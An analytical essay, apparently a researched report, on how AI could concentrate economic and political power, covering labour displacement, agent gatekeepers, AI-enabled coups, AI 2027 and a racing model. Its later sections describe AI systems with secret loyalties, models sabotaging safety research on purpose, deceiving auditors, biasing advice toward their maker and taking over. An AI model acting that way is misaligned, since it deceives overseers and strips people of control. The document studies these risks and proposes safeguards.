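Acemoglu and Johnson find the same pattern in the early Industrial Revolution, when textile machines enriched factory owners while most workers' wages barely rose for decades. Pay improved once new industries created new kinds of work and workers gained unions and the vote. Acemoglu and Johnson fear that the first stage will repeat with AI, since technology leaders want machines that match human abilities and managers want lower wage bills.

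Their argument does not depend on AI being concentrated in a few firms. A thousand small developers would also sell chatbots to call centres if call centres wanted them, and US tax law encourages the purchase by taxing wages more heavily than software and equipment. Concentration makes a smaller difference, by letting a few people choose what most researchers work on, based on their own idea of progress.

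It is also unclear whether AI is now raising or lowering wages. In November 2026, the chair of the US Federal Reserve, Kevin Warsh, said that his staff were modelling one scenario in which AI displaces jobs and another in which workers share broadly in the gains. He called both scenarios illustrations and said that productivity growth had not yet clearly picked up, according to Freedom Bunker's *Gensler Warns AI Bubble Will Burst Before 2028* (2026).

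### Personal agents as gatekeepers

Max von Thun directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. His scenario, in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* (November 2026), begins with the problem that models have become so alike for most tasks that customers can easily switch between them. Developers need another way to keep customers, and personal AI agents offer one. Within a few months, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX all moved into personal agents, joining Google and Microsoft. The agents can already buy products, send emails and make reservations.

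Over time, an agent learns in detail what its user likes and needs. The user also connects it to a bank, a calendar, an email account and social media. To switch to another agent, the user has to reconnect every service and teach the new agent from the beginning.

The largest firms put their agents inside products people already use. Google combines Gemini with Search and Android, Meta combines Muse with WhatsApp and Instagram, and Microsoft combines Copilot with Office. Von Thun says these firms also restrict rivals' access to those products and buy possible challengers. The market then tips toward one agent or a handful.

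The firm that owns a dominant AI agent stands between buyers and sellers. For example, a traveler asks the agent for a hotel room in Lisbon, and two hotels suit the request equally well. The agent books the one that pays its owner a commission. The traveler never saw a list of hotels, so they can't tell why the agent chose that one. The other hotel loses business until it pays too, and both hotels raise their prices to cover the commission.

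Von Thun expects the owners of such agents to impose unfair terms on sellers, collect their commercial data and exploit individual customers' weaknesses. Outside shopping, he fears that news outlets would lose readers to personalised summaries, and that companies or governments could use the information the agents hold to spy on people or even blackmail them. He also fears that many agents buying or selling the same investments at once could unsettle financial markets.

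He concedes that the market for agents is still competitive, and the step from there to monopoly is the least certain part of his scenario. People can use two agents, just as they carry two payment cards. An agent that can manage someone's accounts should also be able to move that person's data to a competitor, but only if the owners of the phone's operating system, the messaging app and the old agent allow it. Their control over access is therefore a bigger worry than the agent's memory of its user. The commissions are easy to believe because Apple and Google have charged many app developers up to 30 percent of sales in their app stores for years. The warnings about blackmail and financial instability are much more speculative.

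### A bust that leaves the giants stronger

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a collapse like those of the American railroads could let dominant AI firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. After a financial panic in 1873, bankers led by J.P. Morgan reorganised bankrupt lines. By the early 1900s, seven groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track, according to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. The AI boom may be larger than the railroad boom. Prospect's *AI's railroad to corruption* cites an estimate that American spending on AI data centres from 2025 to 2032 will equal 3.63 percent of national income a year, compared with 2.24 percent for the railroads between 1870 and 1890.

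Several other writers have given compatible accounts of how a collapse in AI could unfold, starting with overbuilding. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a paper published by Vanderbilt University, puts the projected 2026 capital spending of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle at about $700 billion. West (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee that such firms for years paid for most of their data centres out of revenue. Smaller cloud companies, known as neoclouds, have to borrow. Freedom Bunker reports that the largest, CoreWeave, owes $47 billion and expects to pay $1.1 billion in interest in a single quarter.

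Next, income falls short of what investors expected and lenders pull back. Signs of this appeared in late 2026. Elon Musk wrote in October that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres. In November, Krugman noted in *After the Bubble Bursts* that shares in the largest data-centre owners had fallen 27 percent from their peak, though he did not claim to know whether this was the turning point.

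The companies with the most debt fail first. Gary Gensler, a former head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, expects bankruptcies among the neoclouds but thinks that "the major companies will survive". The survivors can then buy staff, technology and equipment cheaply, and Mint suggests that a loss of confidence could turn the AI start-up market into a fire sale. Chi Onwurah, a British member of parliament, describes something similar in *Dot-Com lessons for the AI bubble* (2026). She recalls losing her job when the telecoms company she worked for collapsed in the early 2000s, and writes that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and later Facebook bought would-be rivals and grew into today's giants.

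That history also supports the opposite view, because the crash removed some powerful companies and made room for new ones. AOL, one of the giants of the day, never recovered its position. Google was only a few years old at the time, Amazon's shares had lost more than 90% of their value, and Facebook did not exist.

Today's large technology firms could also suffer more than the scenario assumes. They have invested in the AI developers that rent their data centres, so the failure of one developer would cost them both an investment and a customer. They may also have to compete for assets sold off in a crash. *What will an AI crash look like?* (Nandlall, 2026) suggests that utilities and infrastructure funds could buy them cheaply. *The AI bubble has lost its bubble-blower*, in The Indian Express, describes a possible "good bust" in which idle data centres serve drug discovery and climate research,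 much as leftover fibre-optic cable made internet access cheap after 2000.

But cable lasts for decades, while AI chips lose most of their value within a few years. Princeton CITP also doubts that the benefits would spread as widely as in earlier busts, but suggests that open-weight models could be the useful thing left behind. Wheeler's fear is most convincing for engineers and technology, which the big firms can use immediately. Buildings and power connections are useful to a much wider range of buyers.

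A government rescue could also help large technology firms by sparing them the losses. Scherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* opposes a rescue, arguing that it would make everyone else pay for the companies' gamble.

### When the owners no longer need workers

The dominant firms still need customers, staff and suppliers. In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine ask what happens if those firms stop needing people's work. They assume that AI will eventually do nearly all jobs better and more cheaply than people can.

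In this account, companies first stop hiring junior staff, then automate the layers above them. Income that used to go to workers goes to whoever owns the AI and the data centres, and governments come to rely on taxes from those owners. States and companies now pay for schools, hospitals and roads partly because educated, healthy people produce more. Once people's work adds almost nothing, that reason disappears, and people can no longer threaten to strike or to take their skills elsewhere. This can happen without anyone wishing them harm, because the powerful get a better return from investing in AI than in people.

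Jan Kulveit and five co-authors take the argument further in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They observe that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, states need soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and a culture needs people to create and pass on its ideas. If AI takes over these roles one at a time, people lose influence over all three. The losses also reinforce one another. For example, a company that depends on AI can lobby for laws that favour AI, and those laws make it easier for other companies to replace their staff.

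Drago and Laine fear that a small group of owners will hold nearly all the power, while Kulveit and his co-authors think the owners could lose it too. A chief executive who makes every decision personally will fall behind one who lets AI decide, so competition pushes both to hand more decisions to AI. This could happen even if every AI system obeyed its owner.

### The comparison with oil states

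Drago and Laine take their title from the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries with valuable natural resources to be poor or badly governed. A ruler who earns enough from oil doesn't need to tax the population, so has less reason to educate people or give them a say. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), Michael Ross found that since the late 1970s, authoritarian countries with a lot of oil had become democracies less often than those without it. Other political scientists dispute how general the pattern is. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no such effect.

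The comparison works best for public finance. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes supply about four-fifths of US federal revenue, and most of that comes from people's work. If wages collapsed and a few AI firms became the main taxpayers, the government would have strong reasons to please those firms.

The comparison with oil-rich states works less well as a forecast of how people would live. Kuwait and Qatar pay generously for their citizens' education and health care, although they depend little on their citizens' taxes. But those citizens have limited political power, and the foreign workers who do most of the labour have much less. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and its voters made sure the state saved much of the income for them. Today's democracies would face advanced AI with institutions more like Norway's than Venezuela's.

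Oil is also easier to monopolise than AI, because an oil field is fixed in place and can't be copied the way an open-weight model can. A survey of 200 companies, cited by Bloomberg Opinion, found that such models now account for more than a third of companies' AI use, measured by the volume of text processed. But running models still takes chips and electricity, which are scarce in much the way oil is.

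The hardest question is whether people keep political power when nobody needs their work. Pensioners are an encouraging example, because most do no paid work, yet elected governments spend heavily on them. Kulveit and his co-authors could answer that pensioners' votes count because the state still depends on other people to staff its offices and obey its laws. If AI did that work too, officials would find it much easier to ignore an election. No country has been in that position, so the history of oil states cannot settle the question.

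### The remedies and the economic replies

Critics of market power want to separate business lines that give a firm power over its own competitors. A cloud provider might have to give up its stakes in AI developers, or stop selling applications that compete with its customers' products. In *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, Sharma (2026) argues that US authorities should unwind the shareholdings between cloud companies and AI developers, partly to keep one firm's failure from bringing down the others.

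Economists reply that splitting a firm that has a monopoly in both cloud computing and an application can raise prices. Suppose the application sells 100 units minus its price in dollars, so a price of $50 sells 50 units, and production costs nothing. A firm that owns both the cloud and the application makes the most profit by charging $50. If two firms own them, the cloud company charges the application company $50 a unit. The application company adds its own markup, charges customers $75 and sells only 25 units. Customers pay more, and the two firms together earn less. This result depends on a monopoly at both levels and a simple price per unit. Where customers have a real choice of applications, competition removes the second markup, and the case for separation is stronger. Separation can also reduce funding for AI developers, since OpenAI and Anthropic became serious rivals to Google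 with money and computing from large cloud companies.

Interoperability rules would require competing products to work together and exchange data, so that people could switch agents without starting again. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) traces the growth of the digital economy to open internet standards, on which the large firms later built closed services. The usual economic objection, that a company invests less in something it has to share, is fairly weak here because much of what keeps people with an agent is their own messages, contacts and history.

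Experience with telephone networks points to a more practical problem. The US Telecommunications Act of 1996 required established phone companies to let competitors connect to their networks. As Wheeler explains in Brookings' *Governing the AI transition*, large firms that could bundle services and use one to subsidise another still gained the advantage, and the regulator had to settle disputes over matters such as fair connection fees. A regulator of AI agents would have to make similar rulings on price and access, and also decide who pays when a rival's agent empties someone's bank account.

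Governments could also buy compute and offer it to universities and small companies. But even a billion dollars a year would be a tiny fraction of what the five largest American data-centre builders planned to spend in 2026, and much of the money would go to Nvidia and the cloud companies. The AI Now Institute is itself suspicious of spending in the name of "public-interest AI", which it thinks clearly benefits technology companies and may do little for anyone else. A smaller programme could still let independent researchers test the firms' claims, and after a bust it could buy its equipment at a discount.

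None of these measures would end the intelligence curse. Twenty competing AI firms that don't need workers would leave people with as little bargaining power as two. Drago and Laine therefore want developers to build AI that makes individuals more productive, and want many people to own and control it. But employers that keep people in jobs machines can do for less money will lose business to competitors that use the machines. Governments could instead tax the owners and share out the money, if voters still had the power to make them do it.

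## The view that company leaders could seize political power

Drago and Laine feared that ordinary people would lose their bargaining power once companies stopped needing their work. Rulers also need people, and if that need ended, a small group could use AI to take over a state. The fullest account of how this might happen is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects are the most likely to attempt such a coup.

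### Why a coup has needed supporters

Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials to obey orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. Coup attempts are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Researchers at Forethought argue that AI could remove this protection by making these people unnecessary. Robots and drones could replace soldiers, AI systems could do officials' work, and a general strike would achieve little if machines kept the factories running. The new ruler could later replace even the people who had helped him.

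Dean Ball, in *These Parchment Barriers*, adds taxpayers to the list. A state that taxed data centres instead of wages, as in Drago and Laine's account, would no longer need the public's cooperation. Ball leads a team at OpenAI that studies how free societies could adapt to AI. He considers concentration of power the most serious long-run risk, and says he speaks for himself, not the company.

Human helpers also make a bad ruler less effective. The political scientist Seva Gunitsky explains in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026) that the general who wins wars is also best placed to overthrow the dictator. Dictators therefore tend to promote loyal but mediocre people, and their states handle crises badly. AI could let dictators avoid this problem by watching subordinates more closely or by replacing them.

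Seizing power this way would require AI far more capable than today's. Forethought's 2025 paper describes systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. It calculates that if such systems ran as efficiently as a human brain, one developer could run between one and ten billion copies by 2030, each working about five times a person's hours. The paper says many researchers and industry leaders at the time thought AI of this kind could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

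Expert opinion on when AI could do all human work is very unsettled. *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's article for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that AI could do every human task by 2047. The same researchers put the 50 percent date for AI automating every human occupation at 2116, 69 years later, even though the two questions are close in meaning.

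### Loyal workforces, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Forethought's paper identifies three developments that would make a coup easier. One is an AI workforce that obeys a single leader. A leader has to win the loyalty of human staff and can lose it again, but an organisation can train AI to follow its chief's orders. This can happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of the paper's examples, an AI company trains a system to replace its senior engineers and follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but managers answer that these would slow the work. The resulting workforce will carry out unethical orders if they are legal, including some that could prepare a coup. A head of state has an even better excuse for demanding obedient AI, because the commander-in-chief can claim that military systems ought to obey him.

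An AI system has a hidden loyalty if it appears to serve the institution that uses it while secretly advancing somebody else's interests. This is harder to guard against because testers judge a system mostly by its behaviour, and a disloyal system would behave as expected until it had an important chance to help whoever it secretly served. The loyalty is also hard to find by examining the model's parameters, which researchers can only partly interpret.

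*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, provides some evidence of how well auditors can detect a model's concealed aim. The researchers trained a model with such an aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model and its training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. The aim was only to exploit flaws in the programs that scored the model's answers, and no superhuman AI had helped to hide it.

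A leading company's outside auditors might be in a worse position than any of those teams. They would have weaker AI than the company, which might also refuse them access. In the extreme case, only the company itself would be skilled enough to test its products. Armed forces could inspect a system carefully before buying it and still be too late, because an AI workforce with secret loyalties inside the company could build the same loyalties into the systems it made. Forethought accepts that in 2025 this was mostly a future danger, because deception in AI systems was still basic and easy to discover, and few people could have corrupted a prominent model without a colleague noticing.

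The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest systems. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and they may never release the ones that are best at hacking or weapons design. Unlike ordinary employees, a chief executive can demand unrestricted use of those systems.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, explains why a lead of a few months could become a large one if AI starts to do AI research. Suppose that two companies are three months apart, and that research goes twenty times faster once a company has automated it. By the time the second company reaches that point, the first has made five years' worth of progress at the old speed. Police and armies might then have no adequate defence against the leader's AI except that AI itself, and Cotra uses Claude as the example.

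Forethought's authors describe four ways in which someone could turn these advantages into military force.

| Route | What has to happen first | Who is best placed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | Armed forces adopt autonomous weapons that obey one leader | A head of state or senior officer |
| Hidden loyalties | Armed forces adopt AI that secretly serves an outsider | The leader of an AI developer |
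| Hacking | Armed forces adopt autonomous weapons, and one group far surpasses everyone else at hacking | Whoever controls the best AI |
| Secret build-up | AI can design and manufacture weapons with hardly any human help | A company leader with a near monopoly on AI, or a head of state |

Of the four routes, only the secret build-up works if armed forces decline to automate. None of them requires control of a whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other units from intervening, often by convincing them the outcome was already settled.

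### The chief executive's drones

In Forethought's story about a company leader, a company fully automates its AI research, and its systems produce years' worth of new technology in months. The systems take over office work and then physical work, and the company replaces all its employees. It raises trillions of dollars and builds factories and general-purpose robots on a huge scale. The government decides the company has become a monopoly and tries to break it up. The chief executive then orders his robots to make an army of tiny drones, which neutralise key military and government officials. He declares himself acting head of state while thousands of drones patrol the capital.

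This scenario depends on the government acting too late. The paper calls the route a secret build-up, but only the drones are secret. Anyone could have seen the factories, the robots and the dismissal of the entire staff. If the government had put inspectors in the factories a year earlier, it could have prevented the coup even without suspecting one. Factories also need land, electricity and machinery, and their robots need chips that other firms make, so the physical stages should give officials more time to respond than the software stages do.

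The authors expect AI and robots to speed up those stages too. They therefore want governments to supervise factories based on what they could make, since a plant that makes general-purpose drones might quickly switch to weapons.

In another of their stories, Nathan Reeves runs a project in which the US government has combined all of the country's frontier AI development. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse his work, so he makes all later systems secretly loyal to himself. The military tests the systems, fails to detect this loyalty and deploys them. When the president escalates a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House. His plot works because the government's merger of the projects left no other project advanced enough to check his systems.

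### Apex AI and the Omega Team

In the 80,000 Hours article, Hadshar describes a scenario in which a company gains political power without force. In 2029, a fictional American company, Apex AI, builds a system that can do AI research as well as human scientists. Its rivals, including some in China, are months behind. The US government, afraid that China will overtake it, places all American AI development under a secret council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats. It also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

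In one scenario, AI companies pay most of the country's federal taxes by 2032. Apex wants to merge with a competitor, Paradox AI, which would give the combined company 60 percent of the computing power behind American AI. The president proposes to block the merger. The council's economic models predict that if it is blocked, China will pull ahead and the economy will collapse, and the president's proposal is quietly dropped. Those models run on Apex's technology and subtly favour Apex, but less advanced systems can't detect the bias. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers, which run on weaker versions of Apex's or Paradox's models, are told that the merger serves the national interest. By 2035, the two companies' systems draft most of the council's proposals and also evaluate them, so the executives have no need to seize power openly, though they could.

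The decisive step comes early, when the council accepts advice and security from a company it is supposed to oversee. If the president could have ordered a second forecast from a supplier with nothing to gain, the warning about the economy would have been one opinion among several. Paradox has the skill to expose the bias, but it also wants the merger. So the story also works only if no third company of similar strength, on the council or abroad, has a reason to speak up.

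I find no single villain's decision in this story comparable to the order for the drones.

Power passes to the executives through many small choices that each look reasonable, which makes the process harder to recognise and outlaw. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a version in which elections continue and the candidate who offers voters the best material benefits wins. People accept this because they are getting richer, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

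Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) opens with an earlier story of this kind. The Omega Team, a secret group inside a technology company, builds an AI called Prometheus that is very good at improving itself. The team uses it to earn money online, then to produce films and run a network of companies. The team's news channels win the public's trust and shift opinion toward politicians it favours, until the team effectively governs the world. Tegmark's plot depends on the team keeping Prometheus secret while its products are everywhere, whereas Apex's executives only have to hide their AI's bias.

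### An estimate of the odds

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the LessWrong forum user nonplus (2026), estimates a chance of about 23 percent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved. The estimate is one of a set that Forethought's newsletter published on 26 November 2026.

Most of that risk involves a head of government. In the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or a democratic head of government joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8 percent. The author rates them lower because a company's own government can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it.

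These figures are one person's judgement. The author says that the ranges are wide and that the numbers mix "gut estimates" with a simple model, which takes more detailed gut estimates as inputs. The figures also depend on two assumptions. If there is a 50 percent chance that both hold, the company routes add about 4 percentage points to the overall risk. The 8 percent covers only the chance that company leaders rule alone, and leaves out cases where they act as a president's partner.

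Controlling the future is also much harder than seizing a state. According to 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns even 1 percent. A coup in the United States would leave most of the world outside the plotters' control, unless American AI were so far ahead that other countries could not resist it.

### Governments, staff and rivals

The strongest reason to doubt that company leaders could seize political power is that a state has courts, police and an army, and can cut off a company's electricity. But it can't use these against a danger it doesn't know about, and Forethought pointed out in 2025 that companies had no duty to disclose what their internal models could do. California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal models, though this falls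 well short of a full account of what the models can do.

Staff could refuse to help leaders seize power, or they could warn the public. This is a serious obstacle today, because a company needs many researchers to build a model and some of them would notice a plot. Proponents of this view reply that the obstacle shrinks as the company automates the researchers' work. If so, staff have the most influence before the danger is obvious, when they have the least reason to use it.

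Rivals might respond with their own AI. Cotra notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another for two years, so no company can currently overpower the others. She worries that automated research could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one. 80,000 Hours grants that this may not happen, because the acceleration could fizzle out and let slower companies catch up, or competition could keep strong models widely available. Much of the disagreement about company coups is over whether automated research would give one company such a lead, and nobody has yet observed fully automated AI research.

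### When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman

Forethought recommends strong, independent boards as a check on company leaders. OpenAI had something close to that in 2023. A non-profit board controlled the company and had a duty to the organisation's mission rather than to investors. On 17 November, the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors.

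Within days, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Apart from loyalty, they had money at stake, because a planned sale of staff shares valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman was back in charge five days after his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

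OpenAI's directors had the legal power to remove Sam Altman, but pressure from staff and an investor reversed their decision. Nobody had accused him of planning a coup, and the board weakened its case by explaining so little. Still, the episode counts against the hope that employees will restrain a powerful leader, because here they helped one get his job back.

But Altman needed those 700 people to take his side, while a leader with an obedient AI workforce would not need employees' support. A board's decision takes effect because people carry it out, for example by changing the passwords or, at the bank, no longer accepting the old signature. If AI systems loyal to the chief executive did those jobs, they could refuse to carry out the board's decision. Meta's board is already a weak check on its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, because he controls most of the shareholder votes and could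 replace directors who turned against him.

### The executives' own warnings

Some of the people who would hold this power have warned about it. Amodei named AI companies as a source of risk in January 2026 and returned to the subject in a CBS interview in September. When the interviewer asked whether he would give up the technology to the government, he said he would give it up to "the right combination of governments", because a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could. He favoured some form of joint oversight by elected governments and said it would take years to arrange.

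Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes the exchange critically. In February, Amodei had suggested that representative governments might contribute to the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He said he wouldn't involve them yet because legislatures are so slow, so for now Anthropic decides what the document contains. The newsletter argues that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such a technology at all.

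Altman gave a similar warning on X in September. According to The Western Journal's *Sam Altman Warns a Super-AI Is on the Way*, he wrote that the results could be "extremely dystopian" if one person or company used a very powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else. He supported consistent federal rules and independent auditors.

These statements show that company leaders, as well as outside critics, have raised the idea. They are weak evidence that a coup is likely, because neither man described a specific plan or a capability that would make a coup possible. Each man also runs a company that benefits if the public sees him as the responsible leader.

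### Proposed safeguards

Forethought first proposes rules for what AI may do. Developers write documents, called model specs, that describe how a model should behave, and then train the model to follow them. A model spec could require AI to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone get around a company's security or make an AI secretly loyal to someone. Requiring AI to obey the law is not enough by itself, because company leaders could also gain power through legal means such as lobbying, raising money and building factories. The company also writes the spec, so a chief executive who can change it secretly can remove these rules.

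For that reason, the authors want technical checks that bind even the most senior people. Different teams would control different stages of a model's development, and several people would review the code. The company would store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, so that others could tell if anyone had altered it. Independent auditors would search for hidden loyalties using the model's internals and training data, access that determined whether auditors succeeded in the Anthropic experiment.

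Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers, and no one person would command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. If the council in the Apex story had also used advisers from several suppliers, the company would have had much less influence over the merger.

The authors concede that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. They still expect the safeguards to help, because many people who might seize power would do so only if they had an easy opportunity. A government also can't rewrite a supplier's contract alone, and powerful people who don't know who would win have reason to keep one another in check. This reasoning is persuasive for opportunists, but less so for someone who starts early and weakens the safeguards one at a time, each for a plausible business reason.

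Wider access to the best AI would reduce any one group's advantage, but it would also give dangerous abilities to more people. Forethought therefore proposes that strategic advice should usually be available to the public, hacking tools should go first to those who defend critical systems, and several government bodies should oversee weapons research. Cotra would go further and require companies to sell any model they use internally. This would address a company's secret lead in AI more than its accumulation of wealth. Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* describes the danger that a developer could make its AI widely available and still capture almost all of the economic benefit.

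Cotra also considers keeping several companies at the same level, so that none could overpower the rest. But she thinks regulators would struggle to engineer such a balance, and that companies in a tighter race would have less time to make sure they could control their own systems.

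## The view that rivalry between firms leads to loss of control

Another account of how the leading firms could do harm starts from Cotra's concern about a tighter race. Each firm would prefer to be careful, but it expects a competitor to press ahead anyway, so they all hurry. Eventually one of them builds an AI system that it cannot correct or stop. In this account, the harm doesn't depend on anyone wanting political power.

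The best-known version of this view is *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues in which two fictional companies race to build superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and the group drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year for superintelligence, though their median estimates were somewhat later, and they have since moved their forecasts to later dates.

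### How OpenBrain reaches the vote

OpenBrain is the leading American company in the story, and DeepCent is its Chinese rival. OpenBrain uses its best AI for AI research, because automating more of this work lets it pull further ahead. A multiplier measures how much the AI speeds up this research. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain improves its methods as much in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier reaches 1.5 in early 2026, 10 in June 2027 and about 50 that September.

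In the AI 2027 scenario, China merges its AI research under DeepCent, then steals the newest model from OpenBrain, the leading American company, in February 2027. The US government responds with cyberattacks and puts its own security staff inside OpenBrain. The slower American companies ask for rules to hold OpenBrain back, but by then the president supports OpenBrain.

The hurry also affects how OpenBrain builds its models. In March 2027, it lets them reason in long strings of numbers instead of English sentences. They become much better researchers, but people can no longer read their reasoning. Training also rewards results that look good to whoever grades them, and outside a few areas such as coding, the graders can't tell an honest answer from one that only seems honest. After honesty training, the model tells fewer detectable lies, which could mean either that it has become more honest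 or that it has become better at lying.

By September, 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 are doing most of the research. Agent-4 has developed aims of its own, mainly to continue its research and gain influence, and it plans to make its successor loyal to itself. An older model notices that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when random noise disturbs its workings, as if it had been using some of its ability to do the work badly. Other tests suggest that it often thinks about deception when its task gives it no reason to.

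None of this is proof. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, but the rival firm DeepCent is only two months behind. After someone leaks the team's memo to the New York Times, the government sets up a committee of executives and officials to oversee the company, and the committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

### The two endings of AI 2027

In the *AI 2027* race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain retrains it a little, and the warning signs disappear because Agent-4 is now more careful. It designs Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 wins people's trust mostly by ordinary means, such as giving officials excellent advice and trading favours with politicians. It then persuades the US military that China is building terrifying weapons, while China's AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Both countries build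 robot factories under AI direction. According to the *AI 2027* summary, the AI kills all humans with a biological weapon once there are enough robots.

China asks for a truce long before this, when DeepCent is three months behind. China's leader, who fears both misaligned AI and American power, offers large concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" and the race continues. Mutual fear therefore explains only part of the disaster, because the side that is ahead turns down a deal its rival wants.

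In the *AI 2027* slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down instead. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate and brings in several dozen outside researchers. They question isolated copies about the same earlier work and get contradictory answers, which exposes the deception. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and trains Safer-1, a model that reasons in readable English. Safer-1 speeds up research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4.

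OpenBrain loses its lead because of the delay. To restore it, the president uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to close the AI projects of five other American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent. Without this increase, the delay could have left China permanently ahead, so the safer ending depends on a drastic concentration of computing power in one company.

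A committee of between ten and twenty executives and officials, including the president, now controls OpenBrain's AI. Some members fantasise about taking over the world. To restrain one another, they require the full committee to approve any change to the AI's instructions and let each member read what the others ask it. When an opposition candidate wants Congress to take control, the vice president says that Congress would be too slow. The AI turns out to be safe and the committee uses it fairly well, but by 2029 even the richest tycoons rank below the "tiny circle of people who actually control the AIs".

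AI 2027 recommends neither racing nor slowing down, although it considers slowing down the better choice. Both of its endings depend on the technical assumption that ordinary training can give an AI system hidden aims. If alignment were easy, a hurried company might produce a safe system about as often as a patient one. AI 2027 says its story would be more optimistic if AI kept reasoning in mostly honest English.

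### The race as a mathematical model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the same worry mathematically. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

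The value of *µ* determines how much skill matters. When *µ* is high, differences in skill usually decide the race, so a team can gain little by skipping precautions. When *µ* is close to zero, the team that takes the most risk wins.

Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

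The paper looks for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. Suppose first that teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. They all choose the same *s*, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Its own victory is worth *s* on average and a rival's is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so winning instead of losing gains it *se*. The expected benefit of cutting the corner is therefore *εse*/*µ*. The expected cost is *ε*/*n*, since the added risk matters only if the team wins. Teams stop cutting when the two are equal:

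*s* = *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if *µ* is at least *en*.

When *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, each chooses 1/5, and the chance rises to 80 percent.

The results change when teams know more. A team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), capped at 1, so weak teams take the biggest risks. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level depends on its lead *Δ* over the second team. It chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, also capped at 1. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, it accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster.

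The formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More enmity between teams raises the danger. Knowledge of capabilities also raises it, which surprised the researchers. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. But at an enmity of 0.5, the teams in the table are safer when they know everyone's capability than when they know only their own.

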